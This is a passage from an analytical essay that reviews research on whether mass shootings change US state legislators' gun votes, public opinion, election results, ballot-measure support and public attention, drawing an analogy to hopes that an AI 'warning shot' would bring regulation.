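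The result rules out a large general shift, but a few legislators could still have changed a lot. One Republican in the study, discussed below, moved 1.37 points towards restriction. If seven of the 90 had moved that far and the other 83 had not moved at all, the average would have been about −0.107, at the edge of the interval.

The researchers found no effect within either party when they compared affected Democrats with other Democrats and affected Republicans with other Republicans. Widening the affected group to legislators within 5, 25, 50 or 100 miles of the shooting made no difference. School shootings had no measurable average effect, and neither did shootings that killed more than the average of 8.5 people. The researchers also found no sign that shootings changed a district's vote by leading voters to replace the incumbent with someone who had different views on guns.

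The result for Democrats is less informative than it looks, because a Democrat who already voted for every restriction could not show stronger support by voting. Republicans who already opposed every restriction likewise could not vote more permissively, but they had plenty of room to move towards restriction. On average they did not make that shift, which is the kind a warning shot is supposed to produce.

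Estimates for single shootings are much less reliable, because each rests on one or two legislators. The 2025 version reported statistically significant effects for 17 of 28 shootings in six states, eight towards restriction and nine towards permissiveness. It suggested that the direction might depend on features of the shooting, such as who the victims were or how conservative the area was. The 2026 version finds significant effects for only six shootings, out of a total it gives as 53 in one place and 48 in another. Chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% threshold. The earlier mixture of large effects in both directions was probably mostly noise in the scores of individual legislators.

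### John McKinney and Newtown

John McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut Senate, made the 1.37-point shift. His district included Newtown, where the Sandy Hook shooting took place. His Gun Issue Score fell from 0.398 to −0.972, almost two standard deviations towards restriction. The study's estimate for Connecticut Republicans, −1.408, is nearly the same size because it is based on him alone.

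His public conduct fits the score. In January 2013 the state legislature's task force on gun violence held a hearing in Newtown, and the transcript shows the chair handing him the gavel (Connecticut General Assembly, 2013). In April he supported the state's sweeping new gun law and closed the Senate debate by reading out the names of the 26 victims, according to The Nation's *The Promise of Connecticut's Gun Legislation*. WAMC's *McKinney lone GOP CT gubernatorial candidate to back gun bill* (2014) reports that when he was running for governor a year later, the other four Republicans at the first debate all criticised the law.

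Even so, the study treats his shift as ordinary variation. A standard error is usually of little use for judging a change in one person, so the researchers used a permutation test, similar to Luca and colleagues' check with fake shootings. It compares McKinney's shift with the "effects" of pretend shootings in the districts of legislators who never had one, and his was not unusual. Legislators with no shooting in their district also shifted this much from one year to the next, perhaps because different bills came up or because one unusual vote had a large effect in a year with few votes.

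The test can only measure the size of the shift, but other sources make it hard to believe that the shooting had nothing to do with McKinney's vote. He told the Associated Press (2014) that he had felt the need to represent his district's interests. But he also said that Democrats had enough votes to pass whatever they wanted, so the only question was what the bill would look like. WAMC quotes him as saying that Republicans had helped to make it "better for the state of Connecticut". He may therefore have shifted partly to trade his vote, which the bill did not need in order to pass, for influence over the details.

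The study dates the fall in McKinney's score to 2012, but the shooting was on 14 December 2012, so 2013 is the first year after it under the study's own rule. This may be a labelling mistake, since he voted for the law in 2013. If the fall does reflect his 2012 votes, nearly all of it came before the shooting.

Another Republican who represented Newtown, Mitch Bolinsky of the lower house, is not in the analysis because he took office in January 2013, a few weeks after the shooting, and had no earlier votes to compare. He also voted for the law, and a statement on the Connecticut House Republicans' page *Rep. Bolinsky casts historic vote to enhance safety following Sandy Hook shooting* (2013) praised it as "far-reaching, meaningful legislation". Nobody can say how he would have voted without the shooting, but the rule about earlier votes excludes cases like his.

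Other defectors had no shooting in their district. After the Uvalde shooting, two Texas Republicans, Sam Harless and Justin Holland, voted in committee to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles from 18 to 21. Harless called it the least lawmakers could do for the families, but the bill died soon afterwards. Neither man represented Uvalde or anywhere near it, so they would not count as affected by that shooting under the design.

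### What the legislators said

Chen and colleagues also interviewed five current and former California legislators, four Democrats and one Republican, whose districts had had a mass shooting. They had approached 24. Five others refused, and most of the rest never replied or stopped replying, so the five they interviewed may well be people who felt their response had achieved something.

Most of these legislators said the shooting had changed what they did. One Democrat had brought forward legislation as a result. Another said that an advocate who does not act after a tragedy has wasted a rare moment of public attention, which is very close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window. A third described the awkwardness of representing a fairly conservative community where some of the victims' families supported gun rights.

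The Republican complained that Democrats had used the shooting to push through laws that would have done nothing to prevent it, and said that the party had ordered silence on guns. According to the legislator, the party warned that defending the seat after any comment on gun control was "going to cost $1,000,000 per Tweet". The researchers could not confirm this, but they did confirm that the legislator posted nothing about a gun policy proposal for 181 days after the shooting. They give conflicting accounts of the post that ended this silence. The study says it opposed a permissive policy, which would have been a small break with the party, while Kappelman and Chen's article says it opposed a restrictive one, which would have been the party line.

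If the threat was real, it would help explain why so few Republicans changed position. But a single unconfirmed account from one state is weak evidence for how parties generally keep members in line. The silence also fits a simpler explanation, that a Republican in a grieving district saw nothing to gain from talking about guns.

The Democrats' accounts don't necessarily conflict with the voting record, because a legislator can introduce a bill the day after a shooting and still have the same score, having always voted for bills like it. The 2025 version checked for changes in sponsorship in California by counting how many gun bills each legislator sponsored or co-sponsored. In the first year after a shooting in their district, Democrats co-sponsored about two fewer gun bills than the comparison with other Democrats would predict. They had already been diverging from other Democrats before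 the shooting, though, so the drop may be unrelated to it.

### How laws can change when votes do not

Steady votes are compatible with the extra loosening laws in Republican states, because a majority can pass more of what it already favoured.

Suppose a chamber has 60 members who always vote to loosen gun laws and 40 who always vote against loosening them. In a normal year the majority's leaders bring two loosening bills to the floor, and both pass by 60 to 40. After a shooting they bring five, and all five pass by the same margin. The number of new laws more than doubles because the leaders put more bills to a vote, but no member votes differently and every score is the same.

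Roll-call votes cannot show that choice, and they miss most bills, which die in committee without a vote of the whole chamber. Sponsorship is a better guide to what members want on the agenda, because leaders can stop a bill from reaching the floor but cannot stop a member from sponsoring it. Markarian tracked the sponsors of nearly 11,000 gun bills in 46 states between 2009 and 2019. In a year when mass shootings in their state killed ten white people, Democrats each sponsored about 0.3 more gun bills than in a year with no such deaths, a large increase given that the average for all legislators was 0.83 a year. Markarian counted deaths anywhere in the state, while the California check looked only at the legislator's own district, so Democrats across a state may respond even to shootings outside their districts.

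Like the state counts, this design subtracts any reaction that legislators share across the country, and even the 100-mile test would miss such a reaction. The study therefore shows that a shooting in a legislator's own district has no measurable effect beyond whatever effect the news has on all legislators.

Chen and colleagues say their findings challenge theories that treat focusing events as turning points in legislators' behaviour. The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because neither Birkland's nor Kingdon's theory requires legislators to change their minds. Kappelman and Chen write that gun policy "remains frozen", which fairly describes Congress for most of the period but not the states.

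The reconciliation is weaker because the two studies cover mostly different periods. Luca and colleagues' data on state laws end in 2014 and Chen and colleagues' votes begin in 2011, so they overlap by only four years. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of change in legislators' votes to the parties' growing polarisation over guns. In the 1990s, when the parties were less divided, some of the extra laws after shootings may have come from legislators who changed their votes.

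## Surveys and election results after shootings

Legislators who keep their own views may still act if their voters change theirs, or if they fear losing an election. But the surveys best suited to the question show either no shift in support for stricter gun laws after a mass shooting or a very small one. Two studies reported large swings to the Democrats in counties that had a shooting, but those counties were already moving that way. Voters near a shooting do seem somewhat more willing to back a gun measure on the ballot.

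### People who live near a shooting

*Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (Newman and Hartman, 2019) began the debate over how shootings affect public opinion. Newman and Hartman expected a nearby shooting to make gun violence feel like a personal threat and so raise support for stricter laws. They used data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey that in 2010 asked 55,400 adults whether laws on firearm sales should be stricter, less strict or unchanged. About 42% wanted stricter laws. Newman and Hartman measured the distance from each respondent's home to the nearest mass public shooting since 1966, counting any that killed or injured at least three people.

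With other characteristics held equal, people with a shooting in their own zip code had a 39.4% chance of wanting stricter laws, against 32.2% for those who lived furthest from one. The 7.2-point gap reflects a distance of up to 870 miles, because the people furthest away lived in Alaska. The average respondent lived 84 miles from a shooting. The model gives every mile the same weight, so it implies that a shooting next door would make that person only about 0.7 points more likely to want stricter laws. The estimated effect of distance is only just significant, at about 1.94 times its standard error.

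Some of the supporting checks are more persuasive. The relationship was stronger for shootings with more victims, and absent for shootings that had fewer than five victims or happened more than 20 years earlier. Distance from a shooting did not predict views on climate change, abortion, gay marriage or immigration, though it might have if shootings just happened in liberal places. Newman and Hartman found no significant difference between the parties, though Democrats moved least, probably because most already wanted stricter laws.

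But these results compare different people at one point in time, and mass shootings are slightly more common in liberal, semi-urban areas with few gun shops. So Newman and Hartman also looked at the 9,500 respondents who answered the survey again in 2012. Of these, 621 lived within 100 miles of a shooting that happened between the two interviews. They were 6 percentage points more likely to want stricter laws in 2012 than others who had given the same answer in 2010.

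### One panel, several answers

David Barney and Brian Schaffner re-analysed the same panel and found no overall effect. The main reason was a different rule for who had experienced a shooting. Newman and Hartman had counted people only if the nearest shooting in their database, which went back to 1966, was one of the new ones. Someone who lived 10 miles from a shooting in 1999 and 40 miles from one in 2011 therefore went into the comparison group. Barney and Schaffner counted anyone who lived near a new shooting. With a 100-mile cutoff, this raised the number from 621 to 2,592. The re-analysis also compared each person's answers with their earlier ones and added a third round of interviews from 2014.

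Among people living within 25 miles of a shooting, Democrats became more supportive of stricter gun laws and Republicans less supportive, and the two shifts cancelled out. Schaffner explained in Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* that each shooting sets off an intense debate, in which partisans mostly follow their own party's politicians.

Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, conceded that their original rule was wrong but argued that the new one was too. Of the 2,592 people, 70% had already lived within 100 miles of another shooting in the previous ten years. If the first nearby shooting changes people's minds and later ones add little, a sample made up largely of people who have already been near one will show hardly any change. Newman and Hartman therefore dropped everyone who had been near a shooting in the previous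 five years. Among the rest, a new shooting raised the odds of supporting stricter laws by 27% in one model and 41% in another. For someone with a 42% chance of wanting stricter laws, 27% higher odds would raise that chance to about 48%.

However, the 27% is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and excluding everyone who had been near a shooting in the previous *ten* years reduced it to 5%, which was not significant. If earlier shootings were hiding the effect, excluding more people who had been near one should have made it clearer. The smaller sample hardly explains the drop, since the group near a new shooting shrinks only from about 930 people to about 775. The argument also fits poorly with the first paper's finding that people who lived near two or three shootings were slightly more supportive of stricter laws than people who lived near one.

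*The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity* (Baxter-King, 2024) reviews this dispute and describes another analysis of the panel, by Yamauchi. Yamauchi looked at shootings between 2012 and 2014, so the answers from 2010 and 2012 could be used to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand. The analysis found that shootings led people who had answered "don't know" to take a side, but it found no increase in support for stricter laws and no polarisation.

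The panel is poorly suited to settling this. Its interviews were two years apart, so many people answered long after the shooting, and the panel can't detect any change that had faded by then. Few respondents lived very close to a shooting. When the true effect is small or short-lived, the distance researchers choose and how they treat earlier shootings can easily determine the result.

### Before and after

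Another method compares people who happened to answer a survey just before a shooting with people who answered just after it. Unlike a comparison by distance, it can detect a nationwide reaction.

*Critical Events and Attitude Change* (Rogowski and Tucker, 2019) uses a national panel survey that was under way when the Sandy Hook shooting happened. Before the shooting, 22.0% of respondents agreed that federal law should ban handguns for everyone except the police, and afterwards 21.6% did. Among 1,066 people who answered before the shooting and again in January, support fell from 21.9% to 18.0%. Support did not change significantly in either party, and opinion did not polarise. Rogowski and Tucker suggest that when politicians are deeply divided on an issue, people interpret events in line with what they already believe.

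A handgun ban is much more drastic than anything Congress was considering, so people might have become more supportive of milder measures without supporting a ban. CNN polls from August and December 2012 provide a rough check. Support for banning semi-automatic assault weapons rose from 57% to 62%, and support for banning high-capacity magazines rose from 60% to 62%. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the December poll had only 620 respondents, so it could easily have missed a real increase of a few points. Newman and Hartman cite other national polls in which support rose briefly after Columbine and Sandy Hook and soon fell back.

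The General Social Survey, a long-running series of face-to-face interviews with a national sample, covers many more shootings. Between 1987 and 2018, interviews were under way during 23 shootings that killed four or more people. The survey asks whether the law should require a police permit to buy a gun, and about 76% of those who answered before a shooting said yes. People who answered in the two weeks afterwards were 1.5 percentage points more likely to say yes, which is not a significant difference. Support rose by 4 points among Democrats and did not change among Republicans and independents.

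The exception was school shootings, after which both Democrats and Republicans became 9 points more likely to favour permits. This is the best evidence in the surveys that a shooting can persuade people who are usually sceptical of gun control, but it comes from only three shootings, and it is odd that independents' views did not change when both parties' did. Sandy Hook, also a school shooting, produced no such shift in Rogowski and Tucker's panel, though their question was about a much stricter law.

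Baxter-King had far more data, with nearly 500,000 interviews from a weekly survey that ran from July 2019 to January 2021. Ten mass shootings occurred in that period. Respondents said whether they supported each of four policies: background checks on all gun purchases, a ban on assault rifles, a ten-bullet limit on magazines and a ban on all guns. Baxter-King combined the answers into a score and compared people near a shooting with people more than 100 miles away, weighting the groups to match on party, education, gun ownership and other traits.

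For people within 10 miles of a shooting, support changed by −0.4 points over the next 20 weeks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to +0.9 points, which excludes a shift as large as the one Newman and Hartman reported. Democrats and Republicans did not move apart either. The local comparison includes only six of the shootings. It leaves out the two deadliest, in El Paso, Texas, and Dayton, Ohio, because they happened within three weeks of the start of the survey. Those two attacks came on consecutive days in August 2019 and killed or injured more than 80 people. A separate comparison of people across the country just before and just after them also found no change in support.

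These results come from a period when the parties were already far apart on guns and people had heard about dozens of shootings, so they show how one more shooting affects public opinion but can't show how the first few affected it.

People can also see a shooting as evidence of a problem other than guns. Baxter-King cites a study by Zhang and Liu, which found that the Pulse shooting raised public concern about terrorism and support for counterterrorism spending but did not change views on gun control. This may be another reason, besides the race of the victims, why no Florida gun law followed.

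### How much people care

An event could change policy without changing anyone's opinion if it made people care more about the opinion they had. Baxter-King also tested this, using a survey that asked respondents to choose between sets of policies. To measure how much weight respondents gave to guns compared with other issues, Baxter-King counted how often they chose a set that included a gun policy they favoured.

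Most shootings made no difference. After El Paso and Dayton, people across the country became about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a set of policies that included their preferred gun policy. Four weeks later, a shooting in Odessa, Texas, with nearly 40% as many casualties, had no such effect. The rise occurred among Republicans as well as Democrats, so it did not obviously favour either side. The rise among Republicans fits issue ownership.

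If partisans take their views from their politicians, as Schaffner believes, then a Republican politician who responded differently to a shooting might shift Republican opinion. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry tested this with 3,000 adults in autumn 2024. Three groups read about a fictional mass shooting and a Republican politician's response to it. The politician offered condolences in the first group's version, blamed mental illness and violent criminals in the second's, and in the third's supported "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous. A fourth group read only about the shooting, and a fifth read nothing.

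None of the responses changed support for any of six gun measures, even when Republicans read a Republican's endorsement of red flag laws. Nor did they change what people thought caused gun violence. Reading one sentence from an unnamed politician in a survey is much weaker exposure than watching months of cable news, so Schaffner could still be right about how partisans form their views over time. But the result gives no reason to think a few changed statements after a shooting would win over a party's voters.

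### Election results

Elections matter more directly to legislators than surveys do. In *Mobilize for Our Lives?*, Hassell, Holbein and Baldwin (2020) combined official records of voter registration and turnout with local, state and federal election results. They found that school shootings had almost no effect on who registered, who voted or how well officials did in elections.

Two later studies reached a different conclusion. García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe (2022) found that "rampage-style" school shootings, which are indiscriminate attacks, raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 5 points in the county where they happened. According to Khan's *Enough is Really Enough*, there have been more than 100 such shootings since the 1980s. Yousaf (2021) included mass shootings of all kinds and found that the Republican vote share fell by 2 to 6 points. Swings of that size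 would worry politicians in competitive areas.

Hassell and Holbein (2025), in *Navigating Potential Pitfalls in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, worked out why the studies disagreed. They put each study's list of shootings through the same simple difference-in-differences model. Every list, including the one from their own earlier study, produced a Democratic gain of 2.6 to 8.7 points, so the choice of shootings did not cause the disagreement. The simple model also implied some implausible effects, such as a 13-point Democratic gain 28 years after a shooting.

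The problem was that counties with shootings were already becoming more Democratic before the shootings, while other counties were becoming more Republican. Hassell and Holbein think this is because shootings have mostly happened in recent years and in places with growing populations, which have also been moving towards the Democrats. Two invented counties show how this biases the model's estimate. The figures are the Democratic share of the vote, in percent.

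| County | Election 1 | Election 2 | Election 3 | Election 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm (shooting just before election 4) | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| Oak (no shooting) | 46 | 45 | 44 | 43 |

Elm's result was 4 points above its pre-shooting average of 48, and Oak's was 2 points below its average of 45. Difference-in-differences therefore gives an estimated effect of 6 points. But Elm had gained 2 points at every earlier election and gained 2 again at this one, so the shooting had no effect.

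When Hassell and Holbein allowed each county its own trend, the large effects disappeared, and almost none of the remaining estimates were statistically significant. They can't rule out small effects in either direction. If a shooting changed votes gradually over several elections, the county trends could absorb some of that change. But a shift that began before the shooting can't be its result, and the simple model without these trends includes it in the estimated effect.

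The effect on turnout is less settled. PsyPost's *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices* reports a newer study in which shootings before an election raised local turnout, especially in heavily Democratic areas, but did not affect the choice of president. Hassell and Holbein had found that such estimates, at least for school shootings, vary greatly with the details of the model.

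### Voting on gun laws directly

Voters also consider the economy, taxes and healthcare when choosing a candidate, so the Democratic vote may be a poor measure of their views on guns. In *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy*, Markarian and Newman (2024) accept that shootings don't increase the Democratic vote and look at ballot measures instead. In September 2016, a gunman killed five people at the Cascade Mall in Burlington, Washington. Less than seven weeks later, the state voted on whether to adopt a red flag law. The measure had qualified for the ballot before the shooting. Washington had also voted on background checks in 2014, so Markarian and Newman could use those results to measure each precinct's earlier support for gun laws.

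Precincts within 5 miles of the mall gave the measure 3.1 points more support than those farther away, after adjusting for the 2014 vote, party trends, gun ownership and demographics. The difference shrank with distance, to 1.4 points at 15 to 20 miles and 0.5 at 20 to 25 miles. Precincts near other malls in the state showed no similar rise. Markarian and Newman found the same pattern for three other shootings, and the study that PsyPost describes found extra support for a 2016 California measure on ammunition sales and large magazines.

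The Washington result on its own is less certain than its small p-values suggest. All the affected precincts surround one mall, so anything else peculiar to the area would affect them all. The two ballot measures also differed, and people near Burlington may simply have preferred red flag laws to background checks. Similar results elsewhere make these explanations less likely.

The effect is also small. About 59,000 people voted within 15 miles of the mall, and 2.9% of that is roughly 1,700 votes. The measure passed statewide with 69.4% of the vote, and an effect of this size would change the result only in a very close contest. Ballot measures on guns are uncommon, with roughly 36 across 26 states, and legislatures pass most gun laws.

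### Popular measures that do not pass

Some measures already have so much support that a shooting can hardly increase it. In CNN polls, 96% of Americans supported background checks in August 2012, before Sandy Hook, and 95% did in December, just after it. Other estimates are a little lower. In Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges*, the economist and lawyer John Donohue puts support for universal background checks at "more than 80 percent".

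Many Republicans also support gun restrictions. In 2018, 84% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans in the General Social Survey favoured police permits for buying a gun. In the 2024 experiment, a majority of the people who read nothing about a shooting supported each of the six measures, including 77% for red flag laws and 56% for a ban on bump stocks, devices that make a gun fire much faster. Most Republicans supported each measure except the bump stock ban, which slightly under half of them supported.

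Yet a Senate amendment to require background checks on sales at gun shows and online failed after Sandy Hook, and as of 2021 most states did not require a check when a private owner made an occasional sale. This is partly because people who like a particular measure do not necessarily want stricter gun laws in general. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 53% wanted stricter laws and 14% wanted looser ones. A legislator who hears only that 90% of voters want background checks may overestimate support for a gun control bill with other provisions.

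The main reason politicians can oppose popular gun laws is probably that most people give guns little weight when they vote. Markarian and Newman collected national and state polls that asked which issue mattered most in choosing a candidate, and respondents rarely named guns. The voters who do put guns first matter more to politicians. Schaffner points out that few members of Congress represent competitive districts, so many worry more about their own party's primary voters than about the general public. Menon's team similarly argues that Republican politicians find it safer to keep a reputation for defending gun rights than to pass the specific measures their voters support. Donohue also blames political spending. A Republican who votes against background checks is probably going against most Republican voters, but few of them will vote for the other party because of it.

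## How long public attention lasts

Most voters give guns little weight, but a notorious shooting can change that for a while. People who expect an AI warning shot to bring regulation are relying on a similar policy window. Attention decay, the fall in news coverage, searches and public concern in the days and months after an event, is a common explanation of why mass shootings lead to so few restrictions. Estimates of how quickly attention fades run from two days to ten months, depending on what researchers counted. Attention fades quickly, but this explains only part of what legislatures did.

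### Downs's five stages

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the best-known account of how public attention fades, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages, largely regardless of whether the problems are getting better or worse.

In the pre-problem stage the harm already exists and may alarm some experts or interest groups, but most people take no notice. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events makes the public notice the problem, and people are very confident that the country can solve it quickly. In the third stage people realise that a solution would take money, as well as sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the way things are. Downs's example is traffic congestion and smog, which come from cars that millions of people like to drive. In the fourth stage interest declines because some people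 are discouraged, some find the subject threatening and others are bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.

Downs called the fifth stage a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that governments set up during the burst of interest tend to survive it, and Downs expected the problem to receive more attention on average than it had before the burst.

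He thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. Gun violence fits fairly well. Few Americans ever experience a mass shooting, tens of millions own guns, and everyday gun suicides and homicides get little news coverage between mass shootings.

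Downs did not say how long each stage lasts, so a campaigner cannot tell from his theory alone whether there are days or months to work with. He thought interest declines as people come to understand the costs, which takes time. If interest vanishes within a week, it is more likely because the news has moved on. Good Authority, a political scientists' site, made this argument after a gunman killed two television journalists in Roanoke, Virginia, and added that the gun debate fades quickly unless politicians work to keep it going.

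Some evidence suggests that governments have to act early in the cycle of public attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's theory, found that organisational activity in government was highest at or just after the peak of public concern.

### Emotions and politicians' posts

Sharkey and Shen (2021), in *The effect of mass shootings on daily emotions is limited by time*, found that mass shootings had a strong effect on emotions, but only in the town or city where they happened, and that the effect was gone within a week. Democrats reacted more than Republicans. The study compared answers from the same city or state just before and just after 31 mass shootings. The answers came from a Gallup poll that asked a national sample, almost every day between 2008 and 2017, whether they had felt sad or angry the day before, without mentioning any event.

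Sandy Hook was the exception, because it affected the whole country. The day after the shooting, nearly 40% of Americans said they had felt sad the day before, compared with 10% to 25% on a typical day. The proportion who had felt angry rose from 12% to 20%. Both figures returned to normal within days. After the Uvalde shooting, Sharkey told readers in *Our sadness, outrage lasts only briefly, just 4 days* that they had about four days to use their anger. He also acknowledged that nobody has shown that the public's emotions affect how legislators behave.

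*Silent echoes* (2026), a newer study, casts doubt on the idea that the effects are only local. It found higher rates of depression and anxiety across the country after public mass shootings, equivalent to about 1.3 million more adults with depression after each one. After the Uvalde shooting, the increase was smaller further from the school. Depression is a different outcome from a day's sadness, so the two studies don't directly conflict, but some of the distress clearly lasts longer and reaches further than the Gallup answers suggest.

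Members of Congress may drop the subject even sooner than the public. *How do mass shootings shape the social media discourse on guns* (Bukhanevych, Succar and Porfiri, 2025) covers 785,881 posts that 513 members wrote on X between January 2021 and January 2023. Only 12,274 contained a term such as "gun", "firearm" or "Second Amendment", although the abstract describes all the posts as gun-related. The paper first models whether a member posted about guns on a given day, which happened about 2.6% of the time. Each extra death in that day's deadliest shooting raised the odds by 13%, and each extra death in the previous day's deadliest shooting raised them by 33%. The odds were 3.6 times as high for Democrats as for Republicans.

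To see how long the effect lasted, Bukhanevych and colleagues used an algorithm that links each daily series to the others at delays of up to a week, then removes any link that disappears after controlling for the rest. The number of deaths remained linked to Democrats' posts on the same day and the next day, but not later. It had no direct link to Republicans' posts. The researchers conclude that the cycle for mass shootings may be as short as two days.

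That figure probably understates how long a notorious shooting stays in discussion. It is based on the Gun Violence Archive's broad definition, which yielded 1,338 shootings in two years, nearly two a day, most of them obscure. Members who had posted about guns one day also had about 4.5 times the odds of doing so the next, so discussion can continue for some time after the deaths stop prompting it.

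They then sorted the gun posts from the day of a mass shooting and the day after into eight topics, using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that looks for words that tend to occur together. A topic with words such as "legislation", "safety", "senate" and "pass" made up 34.9% of Democrats' posts on average, against 9.7% of Republicans'. A topic about gun rights and the Second Amendment made up 6.5% of Democrats' posts and 30.6% of Republicans'. Some of the Democratic emphasis on legislation may come from the passage of the 2022 federal gun law, which fell within the period. Still, the parties talked about different things even when both were paying attention to guns, so it isn't obvious that a longer spike in attention would have brought them closer to agreement.

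### Searches and letters

Searches for information about gun policy last longer than strong emotions. In *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023) studied daily Google searches, tweets, petition signatures and other activity around 44 public mass shootings between 2011 and 2021. They fitted one line to the figures before each shooting and another to the figures after it, then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the shooting.

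After the ten shootings with the most news coverage, searches for "gun control" jumped by an average of 2.18 standard deviations and searches for "gun rights" by 1.86. The half of the shootings with the least coverage had no measurable effect on either search. Signatures on large petitions for gun control also jumped after well-publicised shootings, while signatures on gun rights petitions did not, on average. These results measure the size of the jumps, not how long they lasted. Reny and colleagues say searches stayed high long after the Parkland shooting, but did not estimate for how long.

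They also found that the amount of coverage depended on the number of victims and did not correlate with their race. At least for the years since 2011, this makes it less likely that news coverage explains Markarian's finding that gun laws tightened more after shootings with white victims.

*Online interest regarding violent attacks, gun control, and gun purchase* (Gunn, ter Horst and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on how long public attention lasts. It uses monthly Google searches on these three subjects from 2004 to 2017, and its model predicts searches on each subject from the previous month's searches on all three. An unexpected rise in searches about violent attacks led to an increase in searches about gun control that remained statistically detectable for up to ten months.

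Most of it had gone much earlier, however. About 56% of an unexpected rise in gun control searches carried over into the next month, and 34% of a rise in searches about violent attacks. The time it takes for half of a rise to disappear, its half-life, follows from these figures:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(0.56) ≈ 1.2 months.

The half-life for violent attacks is about 0.6 months, or a little under three weeks, so people lose interest in the attack about twice as fast as in gun control. After ten months, less than 1% of the original rise in gun control searches would be left. The fall in the first weeks may be steeper, because Gunn and colleagues seem to have modelled the logarithm of searches. In that case, searches that had risen to ten times their normal level would fall to about 3.6 times that level after a month.

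Public attention can fall steeply after each event and still rise over the decades. Goss and Lacombe, in *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?* (2023), counted letters about gun law in four large American newspapers. The number of letters jumped after notorious shootings and then dropped, as Downs would predict. But in the three quietest years of each decade, the papers published an average of 19 letters a year in the 1970s and 1980s, 60 in the 1990s, 46 in the 2000s and 104 in the 2010s. Letter writers are unusually engaged, and editors choose which letters to print, though Goss and Lacombe found the same broad trend in all four papers. A legislature that met months after a shooting in the 2010s therefore met when the public was more interested in guns than at the height of a typical year in the 1980s.

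### Buying guns before the rules change

Gun buyers also respond to mass shootings. *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms* cites research by Studdert and colleagues, who found that Californians bought 53% more handguns than expected in the six weeks after Sandy Hook and 41% more in the six weeks after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The paper describes such increases as large and short-lived. *Using Web-Based Search Data to Study the Public's Reactions to Societal Events* reports that searches about ammunition also rose by 155% after Sandy Hook, and about two-thirds of them led to retail sites.

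People might buy a gun after a shooting to protect themselves, or because they expect new laws to make buying one harder. Gunn and colleagues' results tentatively support the second explanation. Over a year, unexpected changes in searches about gun control accounted for 22% of the variation in searches about buying guns, compared with 4% for changes in searches about violent attacks. But the estimates of how one kind of search affects another within the same month are imprecise, and a person who searches for "gun control" may be looking for news of the attack. Searches about buying guns also do not always lead to a purchase.

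If buyers do expect restrictions, a debate that ends without a new law may still leave more guns in circulation. Investors, however, seem to have stopped expecting restrictions. *Traders, guns, and money* (Gopal and Greenwood, 2017) examined the share prices of two gunmakers, Smith & Wesson and Sturm Ruger, after 93 mass shootings between 2009 and 2013. The shares lost between 0.22% and 0.50% a day relative to the returns expected from market movements, and the effect was over within ten days. It was concentrated in 2009 and 2010 and had disappeared by the later shootings. Gopal and Greenwood suggest that this was because investors had learned not to expect new regulation, although higher gun sales could also have supported the price.

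### Waiting for the next session

Fading public attention matters more for state legislatures because many meet for only part of the year. After a summer shooting, legislators may have to wait until the next session to introduce a bill, and then wait again for committees and floor votes.

The table assumes that a legislature opens on 1 January and that attention has a constant half-life of h months, so the share left after t months is 0.5^(t/h). For h, it uses the 1.2 months from Gunn and colleagues' search data and, for comparison, an assumed half-life of two weeks.

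| Shooting at the start of | Months until the session | Left with a 1.2-month half-life | Left with a two-week half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 1 | 56% | 22% |
| October | 3 | 18% | 1% |
| June | 7 | 2% | under 0.01% |

The 1.2-month figure does not account for how the three kinds of search affect one another. Using all of Gunn and colleagues' coefficients raises the shares only slightly, to about 62%, 21% and 3%. If a bill then takes three months to reach a vote, less than 1% of the interest that followed the June shooting will remain.

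By this reasoning, the month in which a shooting happens could matter as much as how many people it kills. Sandy Hook, in mid-December, came at almost the best possible time for a legislature that opened in January. Congress sits for most of the year and can move faster when its members want to. McDermott and Jones (2022) were surprised when President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on 25 June 2022, a month after Uvalde. Fifteen Republican senators had helped the bill get past the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. The law's provisions fell well short of what large majorities of the public wanted.

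### Does decay explain inaction?

Luca and colleagues found 15% more gun bills in the calendar year after a mass shooting. If shootings are spread evenly through the year, the average one happened six months before that year began, and by then searches for gun control would have lost about 97% of their increase. Something other than current public interest must therefore explain the extra bills. For instance, a legislator may have promised a bill in the week of the shooting, or an advocacy group may have had one ready.

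This is not conclusive, because the yearly figures combine January shootings with December ones. The whole increase could come from shootings in the last few weeks of the year, when the public was still interested as the next session opened. A better test would compare shootings early and late in the year. If fading attention is the main obstacle, a December shooting should lead to many more bills than one the previous spring.

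Congress's record is harder to explain by fading attention. Congress's calendar is much less of an obstacle than a part-time legislature's, but it passed no significant gun law between the 1990s and 2022, despite Columbine, Virginia Tech and Sandy Hook. In April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, the Senate rejected wider background checks while Connecticut passed its sweeping law. Public interest had probably lasted longer in Connecticut, where the shooting happened, but the Senate and the Connecticut legislature also differed in who controlled them and how many votes a bill needed.

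Fading public attention also cannot by itself explain why the response differs by party. It should weaken every kind of response in every state, but Republican legislatures pass about twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions as usual in the year after a shooting, while the number of laws tightening them stays about the same.

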